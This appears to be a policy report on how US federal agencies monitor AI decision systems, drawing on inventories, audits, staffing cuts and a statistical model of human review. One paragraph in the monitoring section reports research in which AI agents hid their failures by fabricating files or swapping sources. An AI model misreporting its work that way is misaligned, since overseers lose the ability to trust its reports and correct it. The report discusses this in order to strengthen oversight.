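Inspectors general also depend on the cooperation of the people they audit. When the Education Department's inspector general tried to count the staff lost in early 2025, the department withheld some information and limited access to employees, according to FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees*. It canceled interviews and insisted that lawyers attend, which one of its lawyers called a necessary safeguard during litigation. The auditors resorted to Microsoft Office and Teams to work out who had left. Inspectors general could have even more trouble obtaining the case logs of a disputed AI system.

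GAO works for Congress, so it has no stake in any one agency's software, and it can compare agencies. It can also criticize the White House's rules, as it did over audits of AI that handles sensitive data. But much of its work depends on requests from lawmakers. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a request for GAO to assess what the government's cybersecurity agency could no longer do after losing about a third of its staff. An audit on request can show that monitoring has failed, but it can't replace sampling every few months.

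### Vendors and outside researchers

The vendor knows the model best, can repair it, and may have seen the same fault at another customer. But it loses money if the agency cancels the contract. M-25-21 lets an agency without access to the code or the model test the system in other ways, such as sending it queries and observing the answers. The agency may also give test data to the vendor and get the results back. To keep the vendor from grading its own product, the agency can withhold the correct answers and score the results itself.

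Test cases also lose value once the vendor has seen them. The vendor could train the next version on them, deliberately or not, and the system would then do well on the test without doing better on new claims. Vought encourages agencies to make sure this hasn't happened, which is easier if they use new cases each time.

Agencies must ask vendors of large language models for information about the model, system or data and for a way for users to send feedback, according to ExecutiveGov. OMB lets each agency decide whether to ask for the vendor's evaluations of the model as well. A vendor's general evaluation is unlikely to predict how often the model misreads a disability file.

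Outside researchers have no power over a system, but they may look for harms that nobody inside the agency has measured, as one team did by comparing tax audits of Black taxpayers with those of other taxpayers. They need data for this, and agencies now publish less. Social Security stopped releasing detailed monthly figures on disability hearings in September 2025, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. OPM no longer publishes the race, gender or disability status of federal workers, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). Without those figures, outsiders would struggle to find out whether AI in federal hiring was changing who got jobs.

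### Fewer people to do the work

The federal workforce fell by 10.3 percent in 2025, a net loss of nearly 238,000 people. Pew Research Center puts the loss at 23.2 percent in the Treasury Department, 20.9 percent in the Department of Agriculture, 12.5 percent at Social Security and 6 percent at the VA.

The cuts removed many of the technical staff who could connect case logs, watch data feeds and test new versions of a model. According to TIGTA, the IRS technology department lost 2,497 employees, or 29 percent of its staff, between January 2025 and January 2026. Another 1,143 were reassigned, which brought the reduction to 42 percent. Social Security lost more than 1,100 technology workers over the same period, according to CBPP. The Education Department's technology office went from 92 employees to 44 in early 2025, and the units that measured the performance of IT investments and reviewed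 security had nobody left. The department says it has continued to meet its legal responsibilities, but its inspector general could not verify this.

Agencies also lost people who could review a case and decide it again. About a third of the IRS's revenue agents, who conduct audits, left during the year, as did 32 percent of its tax examiners. Social Security lost 13 percent of its administrative law judges. In February 2026, Nextgov reports, it also told staff from its "risk and quality" unit, disability adjudication and technology to answer phones. How many reviewers moved is not publicly known. A spokesperson said that better technology and processes had made the staff available. That may be true, but moving quality reviewers to the phones leaves fewer people to check the software.

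Replacing these employees will take time. CBPP, a think tank that opposes the cuts, reports that Social Security hired fewer than 100 people in 2025 and that a new disability examiner typically needs two years to learn the job. The IRS also tried to lay off 179 people in its civil rights office and 23 who supported its privacy office, but court orders reversed both actions. M-25-21 relies on offices like these for members of the governance board.

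None of these figures measures how many people monitor AI, and a 42 percent cut in technology staff doesn't mean an equal cut in monitoring, because an agency could protect the few posts that matter most. But the cuts make it harder to assign experienced examiners to re-decide sampled claims, especially while other claims are waiting.

Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who wants AI tools to do the work and report back, called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 in response to this shortage. Will reports that he was talking about IT work and *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. He was not proposing that software decide who gets a farm loan or food assistance. He would let agents run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks, and kept a protected zone around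 its internal systems.

Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and supported keeping a human in the loop. He was mainly worried about AI's threat to security, and he compared using it to giving a gun to a child, since the person who hands it over is still responsible for the consequences. His agency belongs to DHS, which lost only 1.6 percent of its workforce in 2025, so he may find human review easier to staff than Rojas does. But his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on staffing, because an agency without enough people to supervise a system could decide not to use it.

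### Software that monitors software

Software can do some of the monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, much like those Social Security's Insight software runs on draft decisions. Software can also monitor the reviewers. If they spend steadily less time on each case but approve the same share of recommendations, they may have stopped reading the files.

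Mitchell and colleagues also discuss "guardian agents", AI programs that would watch how people work with another AI system and alert them when their oversight seemed to be weakening. Their position paper draws on earlier research but doesn't test these proposals in a government agency. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. For example, an examiner who knows that the software records her reading time could leave a file open without reading it.

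Judging whether a decision was right is much harder for software. Suppose a monitoring program reads all 200,000 reviews in the earlier example, of which 5 percent, or 10,000, ended in a wrong decision. The program flags 80 percent of the wrong decisions but also 5 percent of the correct ones. That produces 8,000 true alarms and 9,500 false ones, and people have to read all 17,500 cases to tell them apart. The other 2,000 wrong decisions are among the 182,500 cases the program did not flag.

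An agency that read only the flagged cases would never find those 2,000. If staff re-decided a random sample of 1,825 passed cases, they would expect to find about 20 errors. From that result they could estimate that the program had missed between 1,100 and 2,900 wrong decisions, assuming their own answers were correct. So even with a fairly good monitor, people still have to read the flagged cases and check a sample of the rest.

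People can also test the monitor by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known mistakes into an AI system's output to see whether human reviewers catch them, and the same method works on a monitoring program. Staff might change a work history in a copy of an old file, leave the original decision in place, and see whether the program flags the case. Nobody has to decide the case again because staff already know the error. But planted errors only test for mistakes that someone has thought of, so the agency also needs the random sample.

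An agent's own report is a weak substitute for either test. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by making up files or replacing sources they could not reach. This is a problem for Rojas's plan, which relies on agents' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's report with the raw log of its actions, which would help as long as the agent can't alter the log.

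The people who check the monitor must also be able to decide a case without it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of automation erodes this skill, and they recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI. Re-deciding a sample of cases would provide some of that practice.

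## What agency inventories and audits show has been done

Each year federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI, with one entry for each use. According to Air Force Times, the entry for a deployed high-impact system also has fields for the required safeguards, including monitoring. These entries are the main public evidence on monitoring, but the agencies write them themselves, and auditors have checked only some of them.

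### What the inventories count

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69 percent. The two percentages differ because of the 2024 total, which FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives as 2,133.

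The inventories leave out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence community, uses that agencies withhold from the public for reasons such as national security, and research that agencies don't intend to put to use. These gaps can be large. The IRS listed 225 uses in its own inventory in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, but the Treasury's public inventory for that year listed 61, according to FedScoop. Some of the missing uses are legally exempt, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the IRS, found that the inventory also omitted some of the ways the IRS was using AI.

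The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026. Congress had made publication mandatory in 2022, and the agency had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

A single system is also hard to follow over time. Brookings notes that some agencies give their entries no unique identifier, and agencies revise their files during the year. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), for instance, lists files from February, April and May for the same inventory.

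### How the high-impact label triggers monitoring

M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor an AI system for errors only if its use is labeled high-impact, and agencies apply that label at very different rates. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact,’* high-impact uses made up 59 percent of the 2025 inventory at the VA, 36 percent at the Justice Department and 23 percent at Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses, or less than half of 1 percent.

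Some of this variation reflects the agencies' work. NASA mostly builds spacecraft, so it isn't surprising that it labeled just one of its 425 uses high-impact. That explanation doesn't fit HHS, because M-25-21 presumes that many uses affecting human health are high-impact. HHS gave the label to two tools, neither of which was in operation yet, so by the department's own account M-25-21 did not require it to monitor any deployed system.

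HHS also removed extra safeguards from uses that had them in 2024. Its Office of Refugee Resettlement receives hundreds of forms a day that raise concerns about the safety of children who have left its care. In 2024 HHS listed an AI tool that would recommend which forms staff should read first, and classed it as needing stricter risk management. A very similar entry for 2025 describes a tool that extracts data from the forms and checks that they are complete, but does not mention prioritizing them. HHS decided that this tool was not high-impact because its output is not a principal basis for a decision.

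HHS may be right about the narrower tool. But if the software failed to extract a sentence about an injury, an employee who worked only from the extracted data would never see that sentence. Monitoring could reveal such mistakes, but the label makes monitoring optional.

Like HHS, other agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly, Quinn Anex-Ries says in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, thinks instead that agencies have been "overly cautious" about AI in hiring. The inventories can't settle the disagreement because they record whether a tool is labeled high-impact but give no evidence of how heavily staff rely on its output.

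An agency may be monitoring fewer systems than its share of high-impact uses suggests. The VA's 59 percent comes to about 217 of the 367 uses that MeriTalk reports, but only 90 high-impact uses were deployed in April 2026. Most of the rest had not yet gone into use or had been retired.

### Where agencies stood after the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies around the April 3, 2026 deadline what they had done to comply. Homeland Security did not publish its update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* examines that update. The table gives the latest recorded status of the main agencies.

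| Agency | What it had done about high-impact uses | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | April 2026 |
| NASA | Was still developing monitoring protocols for its one use and had no independent review | April 2026 |
| Labor | Listed one use, which removes personal details from records, and said that no active use was out of compliance | April 2026 |
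| State | Retired one use and gave no information about appeals for the other two | April 2026 |
| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed uses as not high-impact | April 2026 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed use | April 2026 |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that doesn't sort uses by risk | April 2026 |
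| Homeland Security | Missed the deadline for its update, then published its safeguards for many uses and erased them for others | July 2026 |
| Justice, HHS, Commerce and Transportation | Had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop | April 2026 |

The VA has the most complete record, though the VA wrote the entries itself. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished.

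Relabeling is the hardest of these actions to judge. The two uses the Department of Energy relabeled were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They probably seldom determine anyone's rights, so the original label may have been a mistake. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions, so its reasons are unclear.

Homeland Security's changes are more worrying because they involve travelers and immigrants. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, saying that the database works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision. Critics could dispute that reason, since a facial match may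 strongly influence an officer who is looking for fraud.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, though Homeland Security said it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields. The inventory has no explanation of how the tool qualifies for the exemption for small, short pilots.

In its January inventory, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The July version gives a start date of June 2025, which means ICE had already been using the tool for about seven months in January. Anyone who relied on the January inventory would have thought there was nothing to monitor yet.

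Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment. Anex-Ries asked what happened between April and July to those with no published safeguards. The department may have had the safeguards and not published them, or it may have kept running systems it should have switched off.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to go into hiding while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score hadn't helped as intended. If ICE tested the score and found that it worked poorly, readers could learn more about the agency's monitoring from the results than from any completed compliance field.

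Agencies have barely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department waived the independent review even though it had labeled the tool not high-impact and so apparently did not need a waiver.

Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common. A Homeland Security directive gives the chief AI officer new power to waive the department's own rules, which may encourage this. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Wilkinson that a competent officer could always put together a justification. The directive also instructs the department to share its AI models across offices. Tom Bowman, who also objected to the waivers, warned that an office may adopt a model that colleagues reviewed for a different mission. The original monitoring plan might then miss the errors that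 matter most in the new use.

### What agencies write about monitoring

The published descriptions mostly show that a procedure exists. For example, the VA's Ambient AI Scribe listens to clinical visits and drafts notes. U.S. Medicine reports that its safeguards during the pilot stage include "conducting ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts". That wording closely follows M-25-21 and doesn't specify how many notes anyone checks against the conversation or how many mistakes they find.

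According to Air Force Times, the VA warns in entries for several other health care systems that inaccurate outputs could affect care if nobody detects and corrects them. The VA says clinicians receive training and oversight to reduce that risk. Clinicians are therefore an important safeguard, but the description doesn't include how often they catch errors. The VA also says that its deployed high-impact uses are "continuously monitored".

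VA OIG (2026), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, cites studies of generative AI in which the wording of prompts played a critical role in errors that could influence diagnosis. A hospital that tested only its own standard prompts could miss errors that arise when staff word theirs differently.

Other entries are even shorter. The safeguard fields for ICE's license plate tool all read "in-progress" before ICE deleted them. For the independent review at Los Alamos, the Energy Department wrote, "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." Homeland Security marked the appeal process for an airport screening tool as not applicable, although Bowman thinks the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that general descriptions of uses are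 typically a single sentence.

Entries like these do not show whether the monitoring works. Suppose one agency's tool is wrong in 1 percent of cases and staff correct most of its errors, while another agency's tool is wrong in 15 percent and staff correct almost none. Both agencies could truthfully report that they have monitoring, trained operators and a fail-safe.

To tell the two apart, a reader would need to know how many cases the agency decided again, the error rate and its margin, the detection rate, and what the agency changed as a result. An agency could publish all of this in a few lines. Police and security agencies have some reason to withhold details, and the Justice Department acknowledges withholding some information from its inventory, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. But publishing the error rate of a tool that summarizes benefit claims seems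 unlikely to cause harm.

An empty field is ambiguous as well. Staff may have done nothing, or they may have done the work and never written it down.

### What auditors found behind the entries

In a September 2026 report, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five deployed high-impact systems that help the IRS select its workload using records from a central data warehouse. ExecutiveGov reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21, although the IRS told TIGTA that it had done the work.

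Only one of the five had any documents on testing. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that program managers and data scientists said they had checked data quality for all five. They may well have, but without a record of the method and the result, their successors can't repeat the check and see whether anything has drifted. Care was warranted because the warehouse's internal web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

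The IRS said it had adopted standard data checks in July and would finish the impact assessments by November 2026. That is seven months after the deadline, and the systems were still deployed when TIGTA examined them. The managers responsible said that as of July the Treasury had given them no guidance on how to carry out M-25-21. TIGTA's findings concern documentation, so they don't show whether the systems picked the wrong taxpayers.

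Agencies can also lose what they learn from testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, GAO reviewed 13 purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration, and named early testing and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties.

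The VA, for example, retired a suicide prevention tool in 2023 after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told a vendor that its model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. Neither agency documented what it had learned. In both cases people had found a weakness, which is the useful part of monitoring, but another office that bought from the same vendor might have to discover it again. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

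The public inventories omit the Defense Department, so audits are one of the few ways outsiders can learn about monitoring there. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, cites the department's own count of 378 AI uses. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO selected the ten uses, so the result can't be generalized to the other 368.

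An older audit led to much more specific monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) examined the only two cybersecurity uses in Homeland Security's inventory. Officials conceded that one was not AI. The other detects personal information in reports of cyber threats, so that the government doesn't share it unnecessarily. Homeland Security had fully implemented four of the 11 practices GAO checked, and GAO made eight recommendations.

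By January 2025 the department's cybersecurity agency had a monitoring plan with set procedures and frequencies. Analysts were to check a dashboard each month that included the rate of false detections, and a privacy office was responsible for regular reviews. Outsiders can judge whether such a plan makes sense, which they can rarely do from an inventory entry. GAO has closed all eight recommendations as implemented. Its public summary describes the new procedures and measures but does not give the tool's rate of false detections or how much personal information the tool misses.

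## How much human review costs and when it reduces error

Agencies publish very little about how long their reviews take or how many mistakes reviewers catch. A simple model with invented numbers can still show how review time and accuracy depend on each other. An agency could replace these numbers with its own results from a re-decision sample.

### How the time saving shrinks

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and an examiner needs an hour to decide each one by hand. The caseload takes 100,000 hours. If software recommends a decision on every claim and an examiner spends 15 minutes reviewing each recommendation, the caseload takes 25,000 hours of examiners' time, or 75 percent less.

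The saving shrinks as reviewing a claim comes closer to deciding it again in full. It is 50 percent with 30-minute reviews, 25 percent with 45-minute reviews, and zero with 60-minute reviews. Examiners will also sometimes find a problem and have to decide the whole claim again. If that happens in a tenth of cases and takes another 60 minutes each time, it adds 10,000 hours, and the saving from 15-minute reviews falls to 65 percent.

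Review can take longer than working by hand if examiners decide each claim themselves and then work out why the software's result differed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential article about industrial plants and aircraft, describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

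### When review reduces error

Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Suppose the software is wrong in 8 percent of 100,000 cases, reviewers correct half of its errors, and they wrongly change 5 percent of its correct recommendations. They fix 4,000 of the 8,000 wrong recommendations but wrongly change 4,600 of the 92,000 correct ones. After 25,000 hours of review, the agency has 8,600 wrong decisions, and its error rate has risen from 8 percent to 8.6 percent.

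This happens even though the reviewers are ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. There are so many more correct recommendations that a small rate of false overrides outweighs a large rate of detection. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e,

which is 11.5 when the software is wrong in 8 percent of cases. The requirement gets stricter as the software improves.

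| Recommendations that are wrong | d/f must exceed | Highest f that still helps, if reviewers catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

So a more accurate system needs a reviewer who is better at telling its errors from its correct decisions. An examiner who improved the results of last year's software could worsen the results of this year's more accurate version without working any differently.

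Longer reviews don't necessarily solve this. Suppose examiners ignore the software's recommendation and decide every claim afresh, with yes and no as the only possible answers. If they are wrong in a share h of cases, they correct 1 − h of the software's errors and reverse h of its correct answers, so the formula gives an error rate of h. The agency's 100,000 hours of review then reduce error only if its examiners are more accurate than the software.

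Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in factories and concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She asks whose decision should prevail when the two differ, if the computer is there because human judgment isn't good enough.

Reviewers can more easily catch a useful share of the software's errors, with very few false overrides, when they know something the software doesn't. For example, an examiner who has telephoned the claimant, or who has a hospital letter that arrived after the software ran, can override the recommendation with good reason and otherwise leave it alone.

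The formula also gives all errors equal weight, but an agency may consider some worse than others. Suppose reviewers correct only wrongful denials and introduce only wrongful awards, and the agency considers a wrongful denial twice as harmful as a wrongful award. The required ratio then halves to 5.75, and the reviewers in the example do more good than harm. An agency that defends its reviews this way should be able to state the weights it uses.

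### Reviewing only the riskiest cases

An agency can save time by having people review only the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software gives each recommendation a risk score, and the 20 percent of claims with the highest scores contain 70 percent of the errors. Examiners review those 20,000 claims for 15 minutes each, with the same detection and false override rates as before, and the other 80,000 recommendations take effect without review.

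| | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 5,600 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Errors that reviewers fix | 2,800 | 0 | 2,800 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 3,520 | 2,400 | 5,920 |

Reviewing only these 20,000 claims takes 5,000 hours, compared with 25,000 for all 100,000, and the final error rate is about 5.9 percent instead of 8.6. Review reduces errors only when d/f, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct divided by the share of right ones they make wrong, exceeds the ratio of right to wrong recommendations. These reviewers have a d/f of 10. The ratio to exceed is 2.6 among the reviewed claims, where 28 percent of recommendations are wrong, and 32 among the rest, where 3 percent are wrong. Reviewing the other 80,000 claims would take another 20,000 hours,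 fix 1,200 errors and add 3,880.

The benefit depends on the quality of the score. If the agency picked its 20,000 claims at random, review would raise the error rate slightly, to 8.1 percent. The benefit also depends on whether anyone acts on the score. Better Government Lab's *SNAP QC Data Workshop Summary* (2026) describes a tool that flags food assistance cases for caseworkers, who are asked but not required to review them. If examiners in the model reviewed only half of the claims sent to them, the final error rate would be about 7 percent.

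Selective review is clearly useful in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food benefit that states administer with federal money. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits themselves if their overpayments and underpayments total 6 percent or more. Many states are adding a check before payment, but Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises that checking every case isn't feasible.

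In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used federal records of past errors to simulate ways of choosing what to check. Staff can use a statistical risk score to decide which cases to open, but not where to look in them. Generative AI could instead flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. The simulation assumes that checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and corrects the errors there half the time. It also assumes that one AI flag in five is false, and that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time.

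Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at 6 percent or higher. Using both tools together brought 26 of them below 6 percent. Using risk scores alone brought 25 below it, but the median staff time was about seven times as high. The combination still took less staff time in most jurisdictions under every variation that Chohlas-Wood tried.

These results rest on assumptions about an AI tool that nobody has yet tested on real SNAP files. The times are roughly plausible, since Chohlas-Wood cites one state whose experienced staff could check income alone in under five minutes. The simulation also leaves out false overrides, because a failed check never changes the payment. This probably matters little for flagged cases, because when 80 percent of flags point to real errors, d/f only has to exceed 0.25 for review to reduce error, and almost any reviewer can manage that. It matters more for ordinary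 checks, where the cases staff search are often correct.

The AI in this design checks decisions that caseworkers have already made, so it makes review cheaper but doesn't replace their original work. An agency that automates the decision itself would have no caseworker's decision to check, though it could choose cases for review in the same way.

### What the risk score cannot find

In the model, 2,400 errors remain in claims that nobody opens, some of them because the software assigned high confidence to a wrong answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. The paper points out that systems often can't detect when a case is beyond their ability,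 and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on.

Other errors don't show up in the file. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because no document would contradict the application. In the Massachusetts simulation, the state's error rate was still above 6 percent even though reviewers checked every flag. A risk score can do somewhat better with these errors because it may rank a household as risky without a visible discrepancy, but the reviewer then has to find the problem.

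A score can also work less well for some groups than for others. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants in the model have an unusual condition, and the software is wrong in 12 percent of their cases. Its confidence scores for them are also too high, so only 1,000 of their claims reach an examiner, including 360 of the 1,200 wrong ones. Review lowers their error rate from 12 percent to 10.5, and everyone else's from 7.6 to 5.4. The overall rate is still 5.9 percent, but claimants with the unusual condition now face almost twice the error rate of other people, up from about 1.6 times before review.

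The agency still needs a random sample of the unreviewed claims to find errors like these. By the usual sample-size formula, about 1,120 claims are enough to measure an error rate of 3 percent to within 1 percentage point. If two examiners each spend an hour deciding every sampled claim, and a senior colleague settles the roughly one in ten on which they disagree, the sample takes about 2,350 hours. That brings the total to 7,350 hours, which is 47 percent more than the targeted reviews alone but 93 percent less than deciding every claim by hand. Measuring the error rate for one group just as precisely would add more hours.

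The random sample also keeps the risk score useful. If the agency retrained the score only on claims that examiners had reviewed, the agency would keep finding the kinds of error it already knew about. SNAP avoids this because states have to check a random selection of cases every month. Chohlas-Wood trained the simulated risk score on those records. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organization, the staff who do these checks spend substantially more time on each case than frontline workers do, and often use data that isn't available in routine processing. However, U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* notes that a state's error rate usually arrives two to three months late and comes from a small sample, so states also need quicker indicators.

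EDPS objects that an agency reviewing a random sample finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases it didn't select may never learn of a mistake. EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which amounts to combining random sampling with selective review.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

So far the model has used a detection rate of 50 percent no matter how often the software is wrong, but real reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

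Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She adds that operators won't monitor a system closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She suggests automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

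The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to a claims examiner, who has more to look at than someone watching a gauge, but she is also looking for something rare. If she completes 32 fifteen-minute reviews a day and the software is wrong 8 percent of the time, she will see two or three wrong recommendations daily. At a 1 percent error rate, she will see one about every three days, among roughly a hundred correct ones, with nothing to mark it as different.

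*Signal detection theory* gives a more exact account. Imagine that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's *sensitivity* is how far apart the groups are, and the *criterion* is how much suspicion it takes before she overrides. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, sensitivity is

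d′ = z(d) − z(f),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations. The reviewers in the model, with rates of 50 and 5 percent, have a sensitivity of about 1.64.

Reviewers who demand more evidence before they override a decision will catch fewer errors, even if their sensitivity stays the same. This makes some sense when errors are rare, because most suspicions will turn out to be false. The table shows the criterion for overriding that would leave the fewest wrong decisions for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.64.

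| Wrong before review | Detection rate | False override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 60% | 8% | 17.1% |
| 8% | 25% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.99% |

In the last row, the reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes overall accepts nearly everything and catches one error in forty. A reviewer with this sensitivity could do very little to improve such an accurate system, though an auditor might mistakenly think she had stopped working. The agency would be spending 25,000 hours a year on review for almost no gain in accuracy.

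Experiments support the idea that people change their criterion for reporting a target when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that appeared either about half the time or much less often. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was no target (a standardized difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell images with a target from images without one didn't change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices.

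In a simulated baggage check, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1 percent of bags contained one as when 50 percent did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that people also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. If an agency's review times fall, the same effect might be the cause.

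These experiments used images, and reading a medical file is a different task. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the average of 1.80 is too high. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and claims examiners rarely learn this quickly. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more things as targets when true targets became scarce. A reviewer who did that would start changing sound recommendations. Caruso and colleagues note that this reversal hasn't appeared reliably in visual search, but an agency should measure both rates for its reviewers before assuming that they are too lenient.

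The usual remedies mostly make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct decisions. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In the model, if the share of errors a reviewer caught rose from 25 to 50 percent, and the share of correct decisions they wrongly changed rose from 1 to 5 percent, the final error rate would rise from 6.9 to 8.6 percent.

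EDPS recommends a related method from airport security, where software inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught each one. The evidence for planted items is mixed, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Bainbridge also warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. Planted errors seem more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch than for helping them catch more.

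EDPS also suggests having a second person check important decisions. Whether this helps depends on how common errors are among the claims reviewed. Suppose a second examiner looks only at claims the first wants to override, and the decision changes only if both agree. If their judgments are independent, this lowers the detection rate to 25 percent and the false override rate to 0.25 percent. When examiners review all 100,000 claims, adding the second examiner lowers the final error rate from 8.6 percent to 6.2 percent and takes only 2,150 extra hours. Under selective review, it raises the error rate from 5.9 percent to 6.6 percent, because errors are common among the risky claims and the second examiner blocks too many corrections.

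### Assumptions about the reviewer

Rarity is only one reason why detection may be low. Five of the other assumptions on the EDPS list concern the reviewer's freedom to disagree with the machine:

- automation does not influence human judgment;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- reviewers have the authority to decide;
- reviewers have workable means of overriding the system;
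- explanations of how the system works improve oversight.

Advisers in Poland's employment service could officially override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under such conditions, the detection rate could be close to zero however perceptive the reviewers are. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that explanations help people understand how a system normally behaves, but they may not reveal when the system can't handle a case, and a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

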